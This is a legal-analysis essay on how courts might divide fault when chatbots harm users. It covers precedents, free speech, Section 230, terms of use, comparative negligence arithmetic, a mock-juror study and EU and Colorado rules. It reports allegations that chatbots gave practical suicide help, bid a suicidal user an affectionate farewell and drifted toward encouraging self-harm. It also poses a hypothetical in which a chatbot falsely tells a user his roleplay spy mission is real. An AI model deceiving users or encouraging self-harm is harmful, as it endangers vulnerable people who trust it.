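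OpenAI can rely on the last two points. The reasoning about foresight fits a chatbot badly, because the publisher of *Dungeons & Dragons* sold books and heard nothing from the people playing, while a chatbot receives its users' messages. The Raines allege that Adam told ChatGPT about suicide attempts that nobody else knew of. If so, OpenAI could have responded to what he wrote without screening him before he signed up.

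*James v. Meow Media* (2002) followed a school shooting in Paducah, Kentucky, in which Michael Carneal, aged 14, killed three students. The victims' parents sued companies behind video games, a film and pornographic websites, arguing that this material had desensitised him to violence. The Sixth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the case. It held that the companies owed the victims no duty because Carneal's reaction was too idiosyncratic to foresee, since millions of people shoot characters on a screen and almost none go on to shoot classmates. It also held that his crime was a superseding cause of the deaths. The court accepted that a game cartridge is a product under product liability law, but declined to treat the ideas in the game as products.

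The company in Owen's case would cite *James*, since very few people who pretend to be spies end up on a warehouse roof. But the game makers in *James* sold the same content to everyone, while Owen's chatbot wrote a story just for him, using what he had told it, and continued the story after he asked whether it was true. By then the company's software had information about Owen that the defendants in *James* never had about Carneal.

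In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom enthusiasts picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. Both became so ill that they needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that product liability law covers physical things, not the ideas in a book. It also held that a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of what it publishes. The court feared that the threat of liability would discourage authors from sharing ideas.

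The judges in *Winter* distinguished the mushroom guide from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. They compared a chart to a compass and the guide to a book about how to use one. They added that software that fails to do what its designers intended might resemble the compass. A chatbot resembles the book when it explains a fact, but it looks more like faulty software when a safety filter fails to trigger. The negligence part of *Winter* is harder to apply to chatbots, because a developer's own model composes the answer. Putnam neither wrote nor edited the guide, which it bought from a British publisher.

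Unlike these three cases, *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) involved two-way conversation. It was decided by the California Supreme Court, whose rulings bind Judge Schulman, unlike those of the federal appeals courts. Kenneth Nally, a young man who had received counselling from pastors at his church, killed himself, and his parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist. The court refused to impose such a duty on counsellors who were not therapists and had no custody of him. OpenAI could argue that software should not owe more than a pastor who knows the person and sits in the same room. The Raines would probably answer that the parents in *Nally* complained mainly about a failure to help, while they complain that ChatGPT actively gave harmful help. That answer seems right for the worst exchanges in the complaint but is less convincing for the months in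 which the chatbot only listened.

### The free-speech defence

Awarding damages against a speaker can violate the First Amendment, just as banning the speech can. In *Garcia*, Character Technologies argued that this protection covered its chatbot's replies. Its lawyer, quoted by the Daily Journal, said the relief Garcia wanted "would restrict the public's right to receive protected speech". That right belongs to the listener, so on this view it does not matter that a chatbot has no rights of its own.

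The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, supported the company's request for an immediate appeal. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argues that assembling words to convey intelligible messages "is the essence of speech" and is no less protected when people use a new technology to do it. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* quotes a commentator who thinks creators should not be liable for harmful behaviour by "a tiny fraction of the audience". Without such a rule, everyone's reading would be limited to what is safe for the most fragile reader.

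A user's control over the story does not defeat this defence. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that video games are protected speech. It noted that interactive stories were not new, since children had long read books that let them choose what happened next. Roleplay with a model is much more interactive, but the difference may be one of degree.

The plaintiffs' broadest reply is that a chatbot's output is not speech. According to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, Garcia's lawyers told the court that the company wanted to "radically expand" protection from human expression to an unpredictable system that its own makers cannot fully examine. Tech Justice Law reports that Judge Conway relied on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted that the First Amendment covers everything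 an algorithm produces without human involvement. Conway still left the question open, and FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* criticizes her analysis as "cursory", with some justification.

Plaintiffs are now making the same reply in a federal suit against Google over the suicide of a man who used its Gemini chatbot. MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026) quotes them as arguing in a June brief that "Gemini's outputs are not speech at all". They also argue that nobody has a right to sell a dangerously designed product merely because it imitates human language. Published reports do not show a ruling on Google's motion to dismiss. OpenAI has also raised the First Amendment in a widow's suit over a shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

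The claim that chatbot output is not speech is probably the weaker half of the plaintiffs' case. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans who wanted to receive political propaganda from abroad, without asking whether the foreign senders had rights. If chatbot replies fell entirely outside the First Amendment, a state could ban chatbots from criticising its governor. On the other side, Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that a federal judge in California found no protected speech in the algorithms that choose "interesting" posts for children. But those algorithms select what other people have written, while a chatbot writes the sentences itself.

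A more modest reply is that the output is speech, but the First Amendment doesn't protect all of it. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, made this point to Bloomberg Law, noting that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. But in *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), about a man who had urged strangers online to kill themselves, the Minnesota Supreme Court struck down the state's bans on encouraging and advising suicide. It upheld the ban on assisting suicide, even where the assistance consisted only of words. Under that approach, the family's best evidence in *Raine* would be the practical information, while general expressions of sympathy with their son's despair might be protected.

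A California precedent suits Owen better. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The state's Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the station and rejected its free-speech defence because the First Amendment does not excuse physical injury simply because words caused it. The station sent people into real traffic as part of a game, and Owen's handler likewise sent him to a real place. However, Owen had asked for his game, while the station had started its own.

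Courts have long held speakers liable for defamation, which covers some of the harm that words cause. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July a court refused to dismiss a claim by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by Google's AI. Defamation has its own rules, and the court's refusal decides little about physical injury. But it makes it harder to argue that a company can never be liable for sentences written entirely by its model.

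### Section 230 and a model's own words

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a person defames a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue that person but generally not Facebook. The law therefore protects a chatbot company only if the harmful words came from another person or firm.

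The company's best argument is that users are, in a sense, the source of the model's output. The model learned from text that other people wrote, and it produces nothing until a user prompts it. This argument may be strongest for roleplay, where the user can supply the characters, plot and tone. If Owen had written that the mission was real and the model had only repeated his sentence, a court might well regard him as the source of that claim.

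But the statute counts as a provider anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Owen asked a question and the model wrote the false answer, so the developer seems to be at least partly responsible for it. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 as members of Congress, have said that it does not cover generative AI. The Daily Journal states that the defence "does not apply to AI companies in wrongful death cases". The law will probably settle on that view, but the statement is too confident while OpenAI's plea in *Raine* awaits a ruling.

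Plaintiffs can also avoid the question by suing over a product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed, after their sons died in a crash at more than 100 miles an hour. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not apply, because the parents were suing over a feature Snap had built, not anything a user had posted. For the same reason, Section 230 probably would not bar a claim that an app has no way to step out of a story.

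### What terms of use can excuse

Terms of use are the most direct way to shift a loss to the user, who has supposedly agreed to bear it. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* quotes OpenAI as saying that users "must comply" with policies forbidding use of ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. OpenAI's standard terms have also made users bear the risk of relying on its output, and have capped its liability at the greater of $100 or a year's fees. If such a cap bound Owen, and he used the free version, he would recover at most $100 of his $100,000.

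California's Family Code lets a minor cancel most contracts before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards, and if the minor dies in that period, the heirs or personal representative may cancel instead. The Raines could therefore probably cancel any terms Adam accepted. Some courts have been less willing to release young people from the terms of a service they have already used. In 2008 a federal trial court in Virginia held high school students to the terms of Turnitin, a plagiarism checker they had used, but their dispute was about copyright, not a death. OpenAI says that Adam had no parental permission, so it can hardly argue that his parents had accepted the terms for him.

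For an adult, the effect of terms of use depends heavily on whether a chatbot is a product or a service. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law that courts often follow, says that disclaimers and waivers do not bar a claim for personal injury caused by a defective new product. For example, a disclaimer on the receipt for a new ladder does not stop the buyer from suing over an injury caused by a defective rung. If a chatbot is a product, its terms of use would give the developer very little protection against a claim that its design was defective.

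If the chatbot is a service, the terms could matter much more. California courts often enforce releases that adults sign before risky recreation. In *Madison v. Superior Court* (1988), a 19-year-old had signed a release before a scuba class in which he drowned, and the release defeated his parents' negligence claim. A chatbot company could argue that a spy story is recreation too, although the student had signed a document about the dangers of diving, while Owen clicked past general terms that presumably did not mention losing track of what was real. Whatever its wording, a release in California cannot excuse fraud, intentional injury or gross negligence, which may be one reason the Raines' amended complaint describes OpenAI's changes to its safety rules as deliberate.

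The case for user responsibility would therefore be strongest for an adult who understood a specific danger and went ahead anyway. Even then, some of the surviving claims would be hard to dismiss. Zane Shamblin's parents are also suing OpenAI in San Francisco. He was 23, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* recounts their allegation that when he indicated it was time to end his life, ChatGPT replied with an affectionate farewell. Because he was an adult, no one can object that he was too young to choose, but his age is no reason to let a company sell a product that replies that way. An adult's breach of the rules may still count as evidence of carelessness, and in most states an injured person's carelessness reduces an award without necessarily eliminating it.

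## The case for dividing fault by percentage

Owen started the spy story and climbed onto the roof, but the company built the model that told him the mission was real. In most American states, neither has to bear the whole loss. If the jury finds that both were careless, it assigns each a percentage of the fault, and the judge uses those percentages to calculate the damages.

Dividing fault by percentage fits the evidence from real chat logs. Mehta and colleagues found that users and chatbots each made the other's delusional messages more likely, so a rule that blames only one of them ignores the other's contribution. Percentages also let a court assign a larger share of fault to a user who pretends to be writing a novel to get around a refusal than to one who can no longer tell the fiction from reality.

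The same finding also supports an objection. If the model's answer in the third week changed what Owen believed, then his climb in the fifth week was partly the company's doing, and a jury cannot cleanly separate the two contributions. The usual answer is that jurors compare fault as well as causes, considering how far each party fell short of reasonable care and how closely that failure relates to the injury. Owen could have written most of the story and still be only slightly at fault, because writing a spy story is not careless. Any figure will be rough, but it is probably less arbitrary than making one of two careless parties pay for everything.

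### From all or nothing to a percentage

Under the older rule, contributory negligence, an injured person who was at fault at all recovers nothing, even if the defendant was far more careless. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia still follow it, as does the District of Columbia in most cases. Courts there make an exception, called last clear chance, for a careless plaintiff if the defendant had a final opportunity to prevent the injury and did not take it. Owen could argue that his question about the mission gave the company that opportunity, but the argument would be unlikely to succeed because he could have turned back at any time in the following two weeks.

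California gave up contributory negligence in *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975). Nga Li had turned left across oncoming traffic, and a taxi speeding through a yellow light hit her car. The trial judge found both drivers careless, so under the old rule she got nothing. The state's Supreme Court replaced that rule with pure comparative negligence, under which a court reduces the award by the injured person's percentage of fault. Somebody who is 90% at fault can still recover 10% of the loss.

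Most states use modified comparative negligence, which works the same way up to a threshold and gives the injured person nothing beyond it. In some of these states a plaintiff who is exactly half at fault recovers nothing, while others bar recovery only when the plaintiff is more than half at fault. The law firm Wilson Elser's *Florida's New Tort Reform Package* counts 34 states with some version of the rule, which Florida adopted in 2023. The judges in *Li* considered a threshold and rejected it because it would only move the arbitrary line.

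*Li* was a negligence case. Strict product liability does not depend on carelessness, so it is not obvious how to apply percentages to it. The California Supreme Court faced that problem in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978). Kirk Daly's car hit a metal barrier on a Los Angeles freeway, the driver's door came open, and he was thrown out and killed. His family blamed the door latch. General Motors pointed to evidence that he had been drinking and had not fastened his seat belt.

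The court decided that a jury may reduce a strict liability award by the injured person's share of fault. The majority reasoned that strict liability spares injured people from having to prove that a manufacturer was careless, and that they keep this advantage even if their own carelessness costs them part of the award. The manufacturer still pays for the harm its defect caused. Dissenting justices objected that nobody can weigh a driver's behaviour against the condition of a latch. They had a point about the logic, but jurors can consider how dangerous the defect was and how foolish the driver was, and most courts have accepted that as good enough.

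So Owen's own conduct would still count in California even if he claimed the chatbot was a defective product. The same is true in Florida, where the comparative fault statute covers strict liability and product claims as well as negligence. But in Maryland, a product claim could let him recover damages even if he was negligent, because contributory negligence is no defence to strict liability there.

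### What Owen would collect

A more serious injury better shows how far these rules diverge, so suppose the fall paralysed Owen instead of breaking his hip. His economic loss is $1 million in medical bills and lost earnings, and the jury values his pain and the loss of his former life at another $3 million. He sues both the developer and the owner of the warehouse, who had left the ladder to the roof unlocked, for negligence. The jury rejects the argument that Owen's climb was a superseding cause, which would have ended the claim, and finds Owen 30% at fault, the developer 60% and the owner 10%.

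After the deduction for Owen's share, the two defendants owe him 70% of $4 million, or $2.8 million. How much the developer has to pay depends on which of two further rules applies. Under joint and several liability, Owen could collect the full $2.8 million from the developer, which could then try to recover the owner's part from the owner. Under several liability, the developer would pay only its own 60%. If the owner were bankrupt, the developer would bear the loss under the first rule and Owen would bear it under the second.

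California uses both. Under Proposition 51, which voters passed in 1986, each defendant pays only its own percentage of the non-economic damages, according to the statute's text in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1431.2*. Economic damages, which the section defines as objectively verifiable losses, remain joint and several. The developer's bill therefore has two parts:

- Economic loss: $1 million minus Owen's 30% leaves $700,000, and Owen can collect all of it from the developer.
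- Other loss: the developer pays its own 60% of $3 million, which is $1.8 million.

The total in California is $2.5 million. Florida applies several liability to both parts, so the developer pays 60% of $4 million, or $2.4 million. The $100,000 difference is the warehouse owner's share of the economic loss, which the developer has to advance in California but not in Florida.

Now suppose the jury instead finds Owen 55% at fault, the developer 35% and the owner 10%. Florida's current law, published in the Florida Senate's *Comparative fault* (2026), denies damages to anyone "greater than 50 percent at fault" for their own harm. In California, Owen would still recover damages, but with a larger deduction for his share of the fault.

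| What the developer pays | Owen 30%, developer 60%, owner 10% | Owen 55%, developer 35%, owner 10% |
|---|---|---|
| California | 70% of $1m + 60% of $3m = $2.5m | 45% of $1m + 35% of $3m = $1.5m |
| Florida | 60% of $4m = $2.4m | Nothing |
| Contributory negligence states | Nothing | Nothing |

Near the threshold, one percentage point can decide whether a user recovers anything. If a Florida jury assigned Owen 50% of the fault and the developer 40%, the developer would owe him $1.6 million. If the jury assigned Owen 51%, he would get nothing from anyone. A jury probably could not tell 50% from 51% in a five-week conversation, which is a good reason to prefer California's rule for these cases.

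There is also a serious argument for several liability. The preamble to Proposition 51, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Findings and Declaration of Purpose* (2026), calls joint and several liability "the deep pocket rule" and states that plaintiffs sued wealthy defendants with "little or no basis for finding them at fault". An AI developer could easily become such a defendant. But several liability leaves an injured person, who may have done nothing wrong, without full compensation whenever a careless party has no money.

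Juries can also assign shares of fault to people who are not in court. In Florida, a defendant can blame someone nobody has sued if it names or describes that person in its pleadings and proves their fault at trial. In *DaFonte v. Up-Right* (1992), the Supreme Court of California reached a similar result for non-economic damages in a case where an injured worker's employer was partly at fault but the worker could not sue it. When the user is a teenager, the obvious candidates are parents, a therapist or a school. Each percentage point of fault that a Florida jury assigns to them reduces what the family can collect from the company.

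In California, a developer often could not do the same to a deployer, because courts there hold the companies in a defective product's chain of distribution jointly liable for the whole injury, including pain and suffering. If a homework app built on another company's model had hurt Owen, and he won on strict liability, the two companies would have to divide the damages between themselves.

### Whose fault counts

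Dividing fault by percentage assumes that the user was legally at fault, which is doubtful for many of the people in these lawsuits. Courts compare a child with a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience. Very young children cannot be negligent at all, and California sets the cutoff at age five. Children are held to the adult standard for adult activities such as driving, but chatting on a phone is hardly one of them, especially in an app that stores rated as suitable for 12-year-olds. A jury in a case like *Garcia* would therefore ask what a careful 14-year-old would have done after months of conversation with a character he had come to love. It could still assign the boy a share of the fault, though presumably a small one.

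In a wrongful death suit, the court generally reduces the family's award by the deceased person's share of the fault, and a parent's own carelessness can reduce what that parent receives. The Raines could face both deductions.

Courts disagree about how to judge whether an adult with a mental illness was negligent. In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), the Supreme Court of New Jersey endorsed a capacity-based standard, under which a jury asks whether the injured person took as much care as they could, and described it as the modern trend. The American Law Institute has since taken the opposite position in its restatement of the law on physical harm, which disregards an adult's mental disability in deciding whether the adult was negligent. However, its rules on apportionment let a jury consider the disability when setting the percentages of fault.

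Owen is in an awkward position under either standard. He had no diagnosis, so the company will say he was an ordinary adult who did something reckless. If he answers that he was delusional by the fifth week, the company will ask for proof that the illness did not arise on its own. But if he can show that the chatbot brought on the delusion, it would be odd to hold the delusion against him, since it would be part of the injury.

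*Cowan* is better known for a further rule, under which courts can exclude the injured person's conduct when dividing fault. Marilyn Cowan was being treated in a hospital after a suicide attempt when she harmed herself again and suffered permanent injuries. A jury awarded her $600,000. The doctors and nurses argued that the jury should have been allowed to reduce the award for her own fault. The court rejected this argument because the staff knew about her condition and had a duty to protect her from herself. Counting her act against her would have excused their failure to prevent it.

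The court took the principle from *Bexiga v. Havir* (1972), which involved a worker using a machine sold without a safety device. The worker's alleged carelessness was "the very eventuality the safety devices were designed to guard against", so the manufacturer could not use it as a defence. This part of the reasoning suits chatbot cases well, because a developer looks more like the maker of a machine than a nurse on a ward. If a safeguard exists to interrupt a user in crisis, the crisis seems a poor reason to reduce that user's compensation.

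But that argument, taken to its conclusion, would abolish comparative fault for most safety features. A door latch exists to protect people in crashes, and many people crash because they are careless, yet *Daly* allows a California jury to count the driver's conduct. The *Cowan* court avoided this difficulty by relying on what the defendants knew and on the special duty they owed to a patient. It quoted an Oregon court's opinion about a prisoner who hurt himself, which said that if the prison staff had no reason to know he was ill, they would win because they had not been negligent, rather than because he had been. On this view, no percentage is needed because the defendant either failed in its duty to prevent the harm or had no such duty.

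The outcome for the families in San Francisco depends heavily on how broadly Judge Schulman defines OpenAI's duty. A general duty to reduce a product's foreseeable risks, like the one Judge Conway found in *Garcia*, might not be enough for the rule in *Cowan* to apply. OpenAI can cite *Nally* to argue that only a professional with custody of a person has the narrower duty to prevent suicide. The families' best answer is probably the allegation that OpenAI's own software flagged Adam Raine's messages hundreds of times, which would make the company more like a hospital that knows whom it is looking after.

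One member of the Supreme Court of New Jersey disagreed with the majority's reasoning in *Cowan* in a separate opinion. *Patients' Responsibility for Their Suicidal Behavior* describes an Illinois case in which a doctor, sued over a patient's suicide, argued that the patient had been negligent, and the courts let a jury consider that defence. Behnke (2000), in *Suicide, Contributory Negligence, and the Idea of Individual Autonomy*, treats such disagreements as being about how much autonomy the law should attribute to people with a mental illness. The Illinois patient was living outside hospital, as nearly all chatbot users are, so that case may be a closer comparison than *Cowan*.

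Owen did not mean to hurt himself, but a court could divide his conduct along the same lines. His belief in the handler arguably should not count against him, because a safeguard should have protected him from it. His decision to climb an unfamiliar building in the dark without a torch could count, since that would have been careless even if he had really been a spy.

### What mock jurors do with the machine's share

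A jury cannot assign a percentage to the model itself. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether people want to blame it anyway, and where they place the blame when they can't. In a November 2026 study, 199 Americans recruited online acted as jurors. Each judged two of four short scenarios, none of which involved a roleplay injury: a scam that used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

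In the first of the experiment's three phases, participants divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. In the second, the researchers told them that the AI could not legally bear fault and asked them to divide it again among the other three. In the third, participants learned rules such as joint and several liability or contributory negligence and repeated the task with an on-screen calculator that converted their percentages into money.

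In the first phase, 69 of the 190 participants in this part of the analysis (36%) blamed the AI in at least one scenario. Of the 389 individual judgments, which include those of participants with only one usable judgment, 97 blamed the AI. When participants could no longer blame the AI, some of its share went to the victim, the user or both instead of the deployer in 71 of those 97 judgments (73%).

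One participant had assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When reassigning the AI's share, the participant lowered the deployer to 30% and raised the victim to 25% and the user to 45%. Adding the AI's whole share to the deployer's would have raised the deployer to 55%.

The 73% figure probably overstates the problem, because it includes people who kept the other parties' shares in proportion and scaled them up to 100%. In the example, scaling would have put the deployer at 47%. A stricter measure counts only judgments that gave the deployer less than its scaled share. By that measure, blame moved to the other parties in 26 of 95 judgments (27%). Even some of those 26 judgments may have been reasonable, because the researchers wrote two of the scenarios so that the deployer played no part in causing the harm. About a quarter of the judgments that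 blamed the AI came from those two scenarios.

If real juries behave this way, Owen has more reason to worry than the people in the scenarios, where the victim and the user were different people. Owen is both, so any blame that moved from the AI to either of them would reduce his award. Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care, which would protect a victim when a careless user cannot pay. That rule would not help Owen, because the court deducts his own share first.

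In the third phase, which is relevant to thresholds like Florida's, participants hardly ever changed their findings to avoid a threshold's effect. Among those who learned a rule with a threshold, 10 of 258 judgments crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 among those who did not. One participant did lower a victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve the award, and gave almost the same explanation as before without mentioning money. Real juries may adjust their findings more often. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study by Best and Donohue, which found that juries in states with a threshold were less likely to put a victim above 50% than those in states without one. That study compared actual verdicts, so other differences between the states could explain the gap. The participants in the experiment also decided alone, after reading a paragraph or so, and had no injured person in front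 of them.

### The Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube

In March 2026, a jury divided fault in a social media case that is probably the closest a verdict has yet come to the chatbot suits. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court papers as K.G.M., said she had used Instagram and YouTube compulsively since childhood. She blamed features such as endless scrolling and automatic playback for her anxiety and depression. On the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta, the jury found that the company had been negligent in designing or operating Instagram and had failed to warn of the danger, and that both were substantial factors in harming her.

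The jury awarded the plaintiff $3 million in compensation and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026) puts their shares at $2.1 million and $900,000, and reports that the jury was not unanimous and awarded another $3 million in punitive damages. In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to order a new trial and rejected the companies' argument that Section 230 protected them, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). KFBK News Radio's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reported in July that both companies had appealed.

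The Los Angeles Superior Court's damages form had lines only for Meta and YouTube, and their percentages had to add up to 100. Jurors could not assign a share to K.G.M., her family, or TikTok and Snap, so the verdict was not a finding that she bore no fault. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial began, according to Huamani and Ortutay's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. The 70% is Meta's share of what the two companies owed, and does not measure how much of her suffering they caused between them.

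The defence did try to draw attention to other causes. In *Meta, Google Pivot in Addiction Trial to Accuser's History*, Mekelburg and Spoto describe a Meta lawyer showing the jury a video of K.G.M.'s mother screaming at her. But the jury found that each company's negligence was a substantial factor, which is enough to establish causation in California. The verdict form had no line for the family, so jurors could not reduce the award by assigning the family a percentage of fault. Chatbot companies will presumably want lines for the user and the parents on the form in their own trials, and the argument over whether to include them may matter more than much of the testimony.

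### Reading the shares from the conversation

Chatbot cases have an advantage over car crashes because there is usually a written record of everything the user and the chatbot said to each other. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes that courts use this record to decide who was responsible for what. The paper is mainly about AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as converse, but one of its examples is based on *Garcia*.

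A court would find the harmful step in the log and ask four questions about it, rather than labelling the whole incident. Did the user set a goal? Does a logged chain of smaller steps connect that goal to the harm? Did the step stay within the permissions the user gave? Did the system take a high-risk action, such as an irreversible one, without asking for confirmation? In the example based on *Garcia*, a companion chatbot drifts towards encouraging self-harm although the user never asked for this. Yao concludes that the user's responsibility "detaches completely" and the developer should be strictly liable. A user's fault counts when, for example, the user knowingly switched off a control or ignored a clear prompt to check something.

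Under this approach, Owen's share of the fault would depend on the date. For the first two weeks he was directing a story, and nobody was at fault. From the third week he was closer to a person following the system's instructions. Yao would expect such a person to question what the system recommends, unless the system hides the information needed to do so. Owen did question it and got a false answer, so his share would probably be small, at least for believing in the mission.

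A log records what people typed but not what they believed, which is a particular problem in roleplay. The company also holds the log and could hurt its own case by producing it. Yao would let courts assume the worst when a company has kept poor records, which seems fair. Nobody has yet tested the framework against decided cases.

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) focus on the system behind the conversation. They suggest three kinds of evidence. The goals a developer trained the system to pursue may reveal the developer's purpose, the risks the system predicted show what the developer could have foreseen, and the safeguards show how much care the developer took. A court would then draw a graph linking the people, companies and AI systems involved, and use this evidence to decide how much weight to give each link.

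For Owen, the most useful document might be a record that the company's software had rated his message about the parked car as a warning sign. If it had, and stepping out of the story would have been almost no burden, the company's share should rise sharply. But this method produces far more evidence about developers than about users, and it leaves causation to the ordinary rules, as Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge. Both proposals could improve the evidence a jury sees, but neither includes a formula for using that evidence to choose 60% over 40%.

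### Relative fault in Colorado and Europe

Colorado has written relative fault into a law specifically about AI. The 2026 act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers automated systems that influence important decisions about people's jobs, housing, lending, insurance, education, health care and essential public services. If such a decision leads to a suit under the state's discrimination law, the court divides fault between the developer and the deployer according to how much each was to blame. The act creates no new right for individuals to sue (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*).

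The details of Colorado's act favour developers. According to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*, a developer is liable only if the deployer used the system for its intended purpose, and the act adds no joint and several liability beyond what already exists. The act also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for another's discrimination, so a developer with more bargaining power cannot use it to pass on its share. The act would not cover Owen's case, which involves neither discrimination nor a decision about him. The intended-purpose limit would also work poorly for a general-purpose model, which its developer sells for almost any use.

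The European Union's new Product Liability Directive comes much closer. It treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, so a chatbot released earlier generally remains under the older rules. Liability is strict, and where several companies are liable for the same damage, Article 12 lets the injured person claim the whole amount from any of them.

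Article 13 covers damage partly caused by people outside those companies. If a defect and a third party's act together caused the damage, the company owes the injured person the same amount, but may be able to recover some of it from the third party. If the injured person's own fault contributed, a court may reduce or remove the company's liability. The directive's preamble gives the example of someone who carelessly failed to install an update that would have prevented the damage.

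Under these rules, the first set of percentages would make the developer responsible for the warehouse owner's 10% as well as its own 60%. If a European court allowed the same damages and reduced them by Owen's 30%, he could collect $2.8 million from the developer alone, more than in California or Florida. If Owen's share were 55%, the outcome would be harder to predict, because Article 13 sets no threshold and lets national courts either reduce the damages or award none. The rule on third parties could matter most for teenagers. Its wording appears to cover a parent who failed to supervise a child, so a company could not reduce what it owes the child by blaming the parent, though it could try to in Florida.

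## Whether harmful roleplay is a foreseeable misuse

A jury divides a loss only if the company is liable, and a company may not be liable at all when a user does something with the product that no sensible maker would have planned for. OpenAI pleaded this kind of misuse in *Raine*, and the company in Owen's case would make a similar argument about a man who climbed a warehouse in the dark because of a spy story.

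### From intended use to altered product

American product law now covers uses that a maker did not intend but should have expected, as well as intended uses. It started from a narrower test. In Compliance Magazine's *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?* recounts that in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), the case that established strict product liability in California, the state's Supreme Court described a product as "unsafe for its intended use". Taken literally, that wording would let a maker avoid most claims by describing the product's purpose narrowly.

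A wooden chair illustrates the rough limits of foreseeable misuse. Its maker intends people to sit on it but should expect them to stand on it to change a light bulb, so the seat should hold a standing adult. The American Law Institute's restatement of product liability law gives a more extreme example, in which a student climbs onto the top bar of the chair's back to reach a bookshelf and the chair tips over. The student loses because this misuse is so unreasonable that the maker need not design against it. If the chair had tipped over because the student had sawn an inch off one leg, the maker could argue that it was no longer the product they had sold.

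Section 2 of the restatement includes these limits in its definition of a defective design, which refers only to "foreseeable risks of harm". According to comment m on that section, makers need not guard against every conceivable abuse. But once a use is foreseeable, courts can usually assume that experts in the field knew or could have discovered its physical risks. Under comment p, misuse is evidence on several issues, including whether the product was defective at all, so a jury does not have to treat it as a single yes-or-no question.

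Adler and Popper (2019), in *The Misuse of Product Misuse*, argue that a maker's intentions should never defeat a claim if the use was reasonably foreseeable. This argument applies well to chatbots. OpenAI's terms forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm, which shows that the company has thought of that use.

In Owen's case, it is hard to identify any misuse. The developer trained the model to play characters, so the roleplay was an intended use. Owen came to believe in the mission while using the product, but that belief was not itself a use of it, and the climb took place away from the app. The developer would have to argue either that nobody could expect a user to act on the story, or that the climb was a superseding cause.

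### Who has to prove misuse

California's standard jury instructions make the misuse defence difficult to win. According to the notes in Justia's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*, the injured person must first produce evidence that they used the product in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way, and the maker must then prove misuse. CLM's *California Product Liability Resources* describes the instruction on the defence, which requires misuse "so highly extraordinary" that the maker could not reasonably foresee it and the jury should regard it as the sole cause of the harm. Misuse that merely contributed to the injury can only reduce the award.

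The state took years to settle on this. Mondaq's *Products Liability Update* (2012) describes a committee that struggled with inconsistent decisions, some of which made the injured person disprove misuse while others made the manufacturer prove it. Other states favor manufacturers more. The New Mexico Supreme Court's jury instruction *Foreseeable risk of injury; misuse* (2025) says that a supplier is not liable for an injury caused by misuse it could not reasonably foresee, and its wording does not require that misuse to be the only cause.

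The burden of proof could decide a roleplay case, because a transcript often doesn't make clear whether the user believed the story. In California the company must prove its defence, so the defence fails if the jury cannot tell.

### Superseding cause and the suicide rule

Even if the user did not misuse the product, the company can argue that a later act broke the chain of causation between its conduct and the injury. Courts often test this by asking what risk made the conduct careless. If the app needed a safeguard because users might believe a story and act on it, a user who is hurt doing so has suffered the harm the safeguard was meant to prevent, and the company can hardly call the act independent. But if lightning had struck Owen on his way to the warehouse, the company would not have to pay, even though he would not have gone out without the story.

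Courts traditionally applied a stricter rule to suicide, treating the act itself as breaking the chain of causation. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1881), a passenger injured in a train collision developed a mental illness and killed himself about eight months later. The US Supreme Court held that the railway was not liable for his death.

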